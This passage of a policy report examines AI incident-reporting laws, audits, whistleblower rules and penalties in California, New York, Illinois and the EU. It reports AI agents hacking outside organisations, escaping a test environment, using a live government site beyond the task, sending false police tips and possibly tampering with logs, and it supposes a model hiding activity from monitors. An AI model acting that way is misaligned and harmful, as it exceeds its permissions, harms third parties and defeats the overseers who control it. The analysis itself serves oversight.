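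New York's legislature originally passed a wider definition. According to the National Law Review, it included a critical failure of technical or administrative controls if the incident also gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An escape from a test environment would fit that definition much better. The state dropped the wording when it amended the law in March 2026.

The EU AI Act was in force, although the Commission could not yet impose fines. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that legislators wrote the act's definition for finished AI systems, such as a hiring tool, before they added the rules on general-purpose models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,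 infringement of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property might fit the breach, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and the code of practice has similar wording. LawAI argues that such breaches include attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, partly because both documents mention models that copy themselves out of a secure environment. This reading is sensible, but neither document binds a court.

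The unreleased model causes another problem, because the AI Act mainly applies to models on the EU market. LawAI responds that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and that a report on Sol's role would have to mention the unreleased model to make sense. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the incident.

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI did notify the AI Office, which judged its report insufficient. But OpenAI did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A company can evidently interpret the EU's definition broadly in one case and narrowly in another.

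### Similar incidents and late notices

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers identified incidents they had not previously discovered or disclosed. At least some incidents may therefore have gone unreported earlier because developers did not know about them.

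A reporting deadline that starts when a company detects an incident does not make the company detect it sooner. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which an Anthropic model being tested sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline would have started only in late September, after most of the delay.

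A reporting deadline would have helped in Australia. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for not sharing preliminary findings until it had finished its internal investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

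### Proposals to widen the definition

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had supported only after Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

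The federal government has a broader definition, though only in voluntary guidance. In October NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defined a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. An incident in which an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving is not primarily a control incident.

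The table applies these two definitions and California's to five incidents. Except for California's answer on Hugging Face, the entries are judgements based on what companies and reporters have made public.

| Incident | SB 53 now | OpenAI's wording | Federal definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's agent breaches the Medicare statistics portal | Not clearly | Probably | Yes |
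| An unreleased OpenAI model leaves its test environment and posts to GitHub, a site for sharing code | Not clearly | Probably not | Yes |
| An Anthropic model files 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website | Not clearly | No | Probably |
| An Anthropic model sends police a false tip | Not clearly | No | Probably |

OpenAI's wording covers little beyond the breach that embarrassed the company. In the visa case, the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but used the real website when the practice version failed to load. It didn't need to bypass anyone's security, but officials would still want to know that a model being tested had entered a real government process.

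Another objection to OpenAI's proposal is that the cost of monitoring could protect established developers from smaller rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, made this point to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, though he allowed that the protections might be necessary. The objection has some force against continuous monitoring, which OpenAI says needs a meaningful amount of computing. It has very little against incident reporting, because any company that can pay for a frontier training run can afford to write a short report when its model breaks into someone else's systems.

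LawAI has proposed more detailed amendments. Developers would have to report certain events whether or not they caused harm, including unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, and an autonomous cyberattack. Engineers can observe these events, so the company would no longer have to decide whether one shows increased catastrophic risk. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with less computing power than the threshold. Developers would also need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which would address the delay in Philadelphia.

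*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from GovAI, a research institute, also recommends covering near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It would add rules on what data developers must preserve, and would have them share lessons across the industry.

In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a definition that would cover loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face breach. The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they would have the state expand incident reporting, require verified plans for containing and shutting down models, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. Assembly Bill 1, which includes a provision on loss of control,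 followed in December.

Newsom leaves office in January, but the change of governor may not matter much here. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on "full incident reporting", according to *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026).

SB 53 already contains one way to give the federal guidance legal effect. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, and breaks state law if it fails to meet that standard. But the developer has to opt in, and few companies would volunteer for a broader duty than the one they have.

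### Too many reports or too few

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a hill on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The US aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names from the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a penalty, provided it involved no accident or crime. The scheme has received more than two million reports. Airlines must still notify federal investigators immediately of accidents and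 certain serious incidents.

AI developers are in a different position from pilots because they have lawyers and could use immunity to protect themselves from the consequences of serious negligence. But aviation's division between serious events and near misses is worth copying, with a strict duty to report serious events and a more forgiving route for near misses.

Some companies over-reported data breaches after EU law began requiring them in 2018 to report most breaches of personal data within 72 hours. That September, Britain's data-protection regulator said it was receiving about 500 calls a week about breaches, and that roughly a third of these did not need to be reported. The unnecessary calls wasted some time, but the regulator could usually settle the matter over the phone.

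There are so few frontier developers that regulators should be able to manage needless reports of serious incidents. California's administration counts dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. If there were 100 such cases in six months and each took an analyst two days, two analysts could handle them.

For near misses, it would make more sense to require a quarterly count, sorted by type, than a report on each one. If a developer ran a million agent tasks a day and one in 100,000 set off an alarm, that company alone would have 3,650 events a year to report, most of them trivial. Only near misses that revealed a new kind of failure would need a full account. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest letting companies combine some reports and send a simple notice first when a full one would interfere with stopping the damage.

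A more serious obstacle to good reports, according to Hoefer, is that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. GovAI recommends a trial of safe harbours to encourage early and honest reports. The 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure offers a useful way to limit this protection, because it stops plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but lets them prove the same facts from other records. Under a similar rule, reporting an AI incident would not hurt a developer in court or give it immunity for what it had done.

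Even a well-drafted reporting duty on developers would miss incidents involving models that anyone can download and run, because there may be no developer monitoring their use. Matias and Zhang cite a June demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The victim may be the only one who notices such an attack, just as Hugging Face noticed its own breach before OpenAI did. California's SB 53 lets victims report critical safety incidents, but it only permits the Office of Emergency Services to review their reports, whereas the office must review reports from developers.

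## Checking what companies report

Frameworks, transparency reports and most incident reports are a company's own account of its work. To test that account, an outside auditor can examine the company's records, a regulator can inspect the company or its models, and employees can report what they have seen. Illinois has gone furthest with audits, and the EU with inspections. California does not require audits, so it depends more on employees.

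### The Illinois audit mandate

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. Mission Local notes that California's SB 1047, vetoed two years earlier, would have required annual audits, and that SB 53 left them out. An early version of New York's RAISE Act also proposed an annual independent audit, but the final law does not require one.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as one, whichever is later. The duty to have a safety framework starts on the same date, so an auditor hired in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance to examine. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and some of the first reports may not appear until 2029. Skadden suggests that developers try a practice audit before the duty begins.

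The Illinois General Assembly's text requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. Illinois doesn't license auditors or keep a list of approved ones, so the developer is the first to judge whether a firm is competent.

Neither the developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's pay depend on the results. The act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares presumably counts, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract between the two firms would. The developer also chooses its auditor and can hire a more lenient one the following year.

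There is good evidence that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this for some factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the method of payment mattered by itself. Illinois could try something similar, because it will already charge large developers for the cost of running the act and could add the auditors' fees.

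### What the auditor sees and reports

The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for documents that could help someone steal a model, but they make it harder for an auditor to prove a disputed finding. The act doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or test models.

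The audit covers only the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and misleading statements. It doesn't cover the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections. An auditor would still look at incidents to some extent, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them.

The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", another phrase the act doesn't define. Elsewhere in US law, it usually means meeting a rule's essential requirements despite minor faults. If a company promised monthly security tests in its framework and ran one of the year's twelve a week late, an auditor could reasonably find substantial compliance. That finding would be much harder to justify if the company had skipped the main safety test before releasing its most capable model.

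The report must also describe and explain any material deviations, and readers will probably learn more from these than from the overall verdict. Even if the verdict is good, the attorney general could still sue over a lapse that the auditor considered minor, because the act requires a developer to comply with its own framework and doesn't qualify that duty with the word "substantially".

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may leave its redactions in place, so the auditor sees more than the state does. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

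### Following a framework and having a good one

SB 315 requires an auditor to check whether a company complied with the act and its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe. If the company promises in its framework to ask each new model 50 questions about nerve agents, it passes by asking all 50, even if the answers reveal very little about the danger.

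The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough power to carry it out. This goes slightly beyond checking promises against records. But the act asks for recommendations on how to comply better, and an auditor who thought the framework itself was poor would have no duty to say so.

Testing a model is another separate job, which the EU's code of practice asks outside evaluators to do. The AI Office can examine all three questions in the table.

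| Question | Illinois auditor | Outside evaluator under the EU code | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its framework? | Must check | No | Can check |
| Is the framework good enough? | Not required | No | Can check |
| What can the model do? | Not required | Must check | Can check |

Illinois had a reasonable case for starting with compliance, because an auditor can check whether a test took place before scientists agree on the best test. But compliance audits give companies another reason to write vague frameworks. Reviewing whether frameworks are adequate would discourage this, since vague ones would be the most likely to fail.

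### Too few auditors, no settled standards and the cost

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that few auditors will meet the Illinois act's requirements at first. Accounting and compliance firms may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence from the developers.

This objection is stronger against judging adequacy than against checking compliance. Much of a compliance audit is comparing dated records with written promises, and cybersecurity auditors already do similar work. Latham & Watkins suggest these auditors could acquire the necessary AI expertise by 2028. Demand will begin earlier, because the White House Accord's signatories are supposed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

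The think tank interface answered the same objection when experts were drafting the EU's code. It proposed requiring outside assessments by default and exempting a company only if a four-week search found nobody qualified. New firms would know there was a market for their work, and the AI Office could accredit the good ones. Illinois has no such exemption. A developer that couldn't find a competent auditor there would have to break the law or hire a weak one, and the public would be less likely to notice a weak auditor.

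The lack of specific auditing standards is harder to answer. The Illinois act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have general standards for planning an audit and gathering evidence, but no settled method for auditing a frontier safety framework. One auditor might sample ten release decisions and another might read a policy and interview its author, and both could say they had followed best practice. The act does require the report to describe the auditor's methods, so readers could see the difference unless the developer redacted that part.

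Cost is the weakest objection to the audit mandate, because it applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Even a $5 million audit (an illustrative figure) would take less than 1% of the smallest company's revenue. Time may be a bigger problem, because the engineers who must answer an auditor's questions are often also running the safety tests. Different audit rules in several states would make this worse. Illinois lets a developer follow a designated federal regime instead, but only if that regime also requires independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that neither California's law nor New York's has this condition.

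### How OpenAI's terms limited an outside inquiry

After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let in three outside investigators, though no law required it to. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own account, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes as a 37-page post-mortem. The investigators hadn't seen that account beforehand and did not check its claims.

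*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigators' access in unusual detail.

| Term | What the inquiry couldn't settle |
|---|---|
| OpenAI limited the inquiry to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July | Whether the company missed warnings in May, and how far the agents got into its own systems after 13 July |
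| The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour | Whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and whether it responded well |
| The investigators couldn't run the main model involved | How that model would behave in other circumstances |
| OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Whether outsiders would agree with the investigators about which removals mattered |

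OpenAI had reasons for some of these limits. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to a key internal system on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. Those dates suit an inquiry into the attack, but not one into whether OpenAI should have prevented it, because its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. OpenAI also told the investigators that its own researchers could no longer use the main model.

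The investigators were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, making six days in all. The number of agent transcripts they could read rose from about 285 to about 1,300, and they spoke to nine researchers. They still couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request the data they wanted.

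The investigators took no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. Their need for future access probably threatens their independence more than the free usage does. They acknowledged that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond what the report noted.

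Critics objected more to the terms of the investigation than to the work itself. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the researchers "did a good job" but said little about OpenAI's organisational failures. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that nobody should call an inquiry independent if the company could edit the report and refuse access next time. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more information.

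The inquiry was still useful, because without it the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's own account of what its agents did, including whether they had tampered with their logs. But the investigators had agreed not to assess the company's safety practices, so the inquiry didn't show that those practices were sound. It also didn't settle whether the developer followed its own framework, which is the main question for an Illinois auditor.

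METR has a more demanding standard for a full investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would trace the behaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address them, which could take weeks or months. A company is unlikely to volunteer for one just after an embarrassing incident, so a legislature that wants such investigations would have to require them and let the investigators choose the dates and questions.

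### What the EU can demand

The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how EU regulators depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. Since August, the Commission has been able to enforce its requests.

A check would normally start with documents. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the technical records the act requires a provider to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must explain the purpose of the request and set a deadline, and it can fine a company for misleading answers.

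Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself when the documents are insufficient to establish whether the provider is complying, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts. The office can carry out the evaluation, or the Commission can appoint outside experts to do it.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) spells out the access the Commission can ask for, including a model's source code and weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the provider can't learn which questions they asked and prepare its next model to answer them.

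When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management and staff, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. Banning everyone with a recent contract might exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. METR, for example, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on risk assessments, and also gives the AI Office technical help.

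Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the office's powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI. SB 53 gives California's officials nothing comparable. The AI Office still needs staff to use its powers, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If one evaluation took four people three months, 38 people working only on evaluations could complete about 38 a year, but they also have to read frameworks, model reports and incident reports.

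The EU's code of practice adds a routine check by outsiders whom the company appoints. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, explains that signatories must have independent external evaluators test their models, unless the company can't find a qualified evaluator or the model is "similarly safe" to one that the company has already shown to comply. Whether a model is similarly safe depends partly on whether its benchmark scores are similar. This second exemption avoids needless retesting after minor updates, but it could also exempt a model that scores like its predecessor and behaves differently when it works for days as an agent.

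### Employees who speak up

Auditors and inspectors have to know what to ask for. An employee may already know that a test never took place or that a manager overruled a test result, but could lose their job for telling anyone.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains that California's law protects any employee who reports a violation of it. Only "covered employees" are also protected when they report a catastrophic risk that doesn't involve a violation. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it isn't clear how many people that includes.

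Suppose an engineer who maintains a developer's servers finds that a model has been hiding its activity from the company's monitors. Nobody has been hurt, and the engineer sees a serious danger but no broken law. SB 53 could protect a member of the safety team who reported this, if the danger was specific and substantial. It probably wouldn't protect the engineer, because maintaining servers isn't obviously a job of managing safety incidents. Californian employees also have an older right to report suspected violations of law, as FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* confirms, but that doesn't help much if the company's dangerous conduct was legal.

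The bill once protected contractors as well as employees, according to an earlier California Legislature analysis. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The criticism about eligibility seems fair, because developers often use contractors to test models for dangerous abilities, and an outside tester may see a failure before any employee does. Legislators might have worried that wider protection would encourage leaks of trade secrets, but they could have limited that risk by protecting contractors only when they report to the government.

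It is also unclear what employees who risk their jobs to report a problem could win in court. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers that covered employees may seek damages, a court order and legal fees. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law does not provide compensatory or punitive damages and that its remedies are ambiguous.

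Large developers in California must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. They must send the employee monthly updates on any investigation and share a quarterly summary with officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. The updates make it harder for a company to quietly ignore a complaint. The employee may still be easy to identify, though, if the complaint is about a test that only four people worked on.

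Illinois has copied most of these rules and lets covered employees use the attorney general's workplace hotline. Only covered employees get the new protections, even for reporting violations, and other employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. In the EU, the Commission has opened confidential channels for users as well as employees, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

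### A checklist for reading an audit

Readers can ask the same eight questions about a legally required audit and an inquiry the company invited. The audit or inquiry report should answer most of them.

1. **Who chose the auditor?** An auditor whom the company can replace next year has a reason to be gentle. Appointment by a regulator, or a fixed term of several years, would reduce the pressure.
2. **What else does the auditor get from the company?** Consulting work, free computing and future access can all matter as much as the fee.
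3. **Who set the dates and questions?** If the company did, look for what happened just before and just after the period covered.
4. **Who picked the evidence?** Ten release decisions that the auditor selected at random are worth more than 100 that the company supplied.
5. **Did the auditor go beyond documents?** Interviews and tests can reveal that staff never followed a well-written policy.
6. **What was the standard?** "Complied with its framework" means little until the reader has looked at the framework.
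7. **Who controlled the final text?** The auditor should be able to state publicly that a redaction hides something important, even if it can't reveal what.
8. **How specific are the findings?** A useful report names the missed test, its date and the company's explanation. If a report on a large company finds no faults at all, check how many records the auditor examined.

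## Penalties and the first enforcement actions

A company faces consequences for missing a safety test only if a regulator can act on it. The regulator needs a breach it can prove, the power to demand evidence, staff who understand that evidence, and a penalty large enough to matter. In February 2026, less than six weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, an accusation against OpenAI showed how hard it can be to prove a breach.

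### An accusation that was hard to prove

That month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the model as the company's first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required extra safeguards at that level against behaviour such as deceiving developers or sabotaging safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's complaint that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place.

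OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It stated this condition explicitly in the safety report it published with the model, and called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It also said the model had not shown such autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

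To win a case, the attorney general would first have to establish what the framework promised. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the state would also have to show that the model had the autonomy in question. The state would need engineers who could judge the proxy tests, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence they would need. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

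It seems unfair that a company could benefit from its own unclear drafting. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they also tend to interpret unclear penalty laws in the defendant's favour, and it isn't obvious which approach they would take here.

### Maximum penalties and who can seek them

| | Maximum penalty | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|
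| California | $1 million per violation | Attorney general, through a court |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general, through a court |
| Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general, through a court |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, directly |

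California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalizes developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a misleading statement, fail to report an incident, or don't follow their own framework. The amount depends on how severe the violation is. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* lists the same four violations. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), New York also has a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for companies that don't file required disclosures.

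Both sections name only large frontier developers. California also requires smaller developers to report critical safety incidents, but this section sets no penalty for failing to do so.

The US penalties were once much higher. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was before the legislature. Morrison Foerster reports that New York also cut its maximums, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the remaining stakes "modest".

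Members of the public can't sue for these penalties. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* notes that the Illinois law gives individuals no right to sue, and California leaves penalties entirely to its attorney general. However, California whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

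The Commission has more direct power because it can impose a fine without first persuading a judge. It must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently and let the provider respond to its preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The same maximum applies to a company that gives the Commission incomplete information or refuses it access to a model. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, confirms the €15 million alternative, which matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

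### Would the penalties deter a large company?

Suppose a dollar equals a euro and a company has annual turnover of $20 billion. Its framework requires a month-long safety test, but the company skips the test and releases its new model a month early.

The company normally sells about $1.67 billion of services a month. If the new model raises that by 10%, and 60% of the extra revenue is profit, releasing it early earns about $100 million. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that a regulator detects the breach and imposes the maximum penalty for one violation.

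| | Maximum penalty | Share of turnover | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | 0.005% | $100,000 |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 0.015% | $300,000 |
| EU | $600 million | 3% | $60 million |

None of these penalties would make the company wait. In California, it would come out $99 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught, and restoring the original $10 million maximum would still leave it $90 million ahead.

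The EU result is much closer. A 17% chance of detection would cancel the gain. If the model raised sales by 5% instead of 10%, the gain would fall to $50 million, less than the expected fine of $60 million. But regulators often fine companies less than the maximum, so $60 million is probably too high.

A flat penalty also takes the largest share of revenue from the smallest companies it covers. For a developer with just over $500 million in revenue, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of that revenue, 40 times the share for the company in the example.

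This sum leaves out several things that could make the state penalties more serious. The biggest may be the number of violations. SB 53 sets its maximum "per violation" without explaining how to count violations. If a court treated each of 30 days as a separate violation, the maximum would be $30 million in California and $88 million in New York. A company that skipped a test might also have published a misleading statement about it, which would be another violation.

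Damage to a company's reputation could matter more than any fine. If investors valued the company at $200 billion, a 1% fall in its share price would cost them $2 billion. Business customers might also leave a supplier that had lied about its safety tests. But customers may hardly notice a technical breach that harmed nobody, and reputation will carry little weight with an executive who expects this.

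The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which can cost the provider more than the penalty. On the same assumptions, losing the new model for three months would cost the company $300 million in profit. SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties, so a California official who wants to change how a company tests its models has to use another law.

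The 10% chance of detection is also a guess, and the real figure would vary greatly with the breach. Hugging Face noticed that it was under attack, but a skipped test that harms nobody might go unnoticed. For breaches without victims, improving detection through audits and whistleblowers may do more good than raising the penalty.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack in September. He also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* indicates he wasn't the first to do so.

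On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit is the furthest along of the enforcement actions over the summer's incidents, but its cover page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed warning signs, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public about its safeguards.

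*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from risky practices. The state is also seeking civil penalties, according to Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026).

OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Those steps may help OpenAI argue that a court order isn't needed now, but they are a weaker answer to the claim that it should have had better safeguards before the attack.

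The older laws have practical advantages for the state. The Unfair Competition Law covers unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, so Bonta doesn't have to show that the hack was a "critical safety incident". It also lets a court order a company to change its conduct. Penalties are limited to $2,500 per violation, but the total can be large when there are many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, calculated at $1,250 per violation under this law and a similar one on advertising.

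That case involved a great many separate marketing materials and sales contacts, and it is less clear how a court would count violations in a test that went wrong. "Unfair" is also a much vaguer standard than a promise in a published framework, and OpenAI could reasonably complain that nobody had told it in advance how secure a test environment had to be. The claim that OpenAI misled the public is more concrete, because the state can compare what the company said with what it did.

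The subpoenas have also shown that getting evidence from a company can be slow, even with the legal power to demand it. The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. According to the state, it answered mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has engaged constructively with the office. If a company resists a subpoena in California, the attorney general has to ask a court to enforce it, whereas the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete answer.

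Other states have sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT tells its users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a suit filed in June that seeks up to $10,000 per violation under Florida's consumer law. By November at least eight states had cases against the company over harm to chatbot users. These cases may affect how OpenAI designs ChatGPT, but they provide little evidence about whether it tests its unreleased models safely.

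Four non-profits, including Public Citizen, also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law in November, seeking a court order (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under this law, and must show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to respond to a company's unlawful conduct. The non-profits can rely on that ruling, but they still have to prove their own losses.

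### The EU's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. The EU's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed on 14 October that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She didn't name the companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five days earlier she had said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, so other developers may have received them too.

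On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had neither announced a formal investigation nor fined either company.

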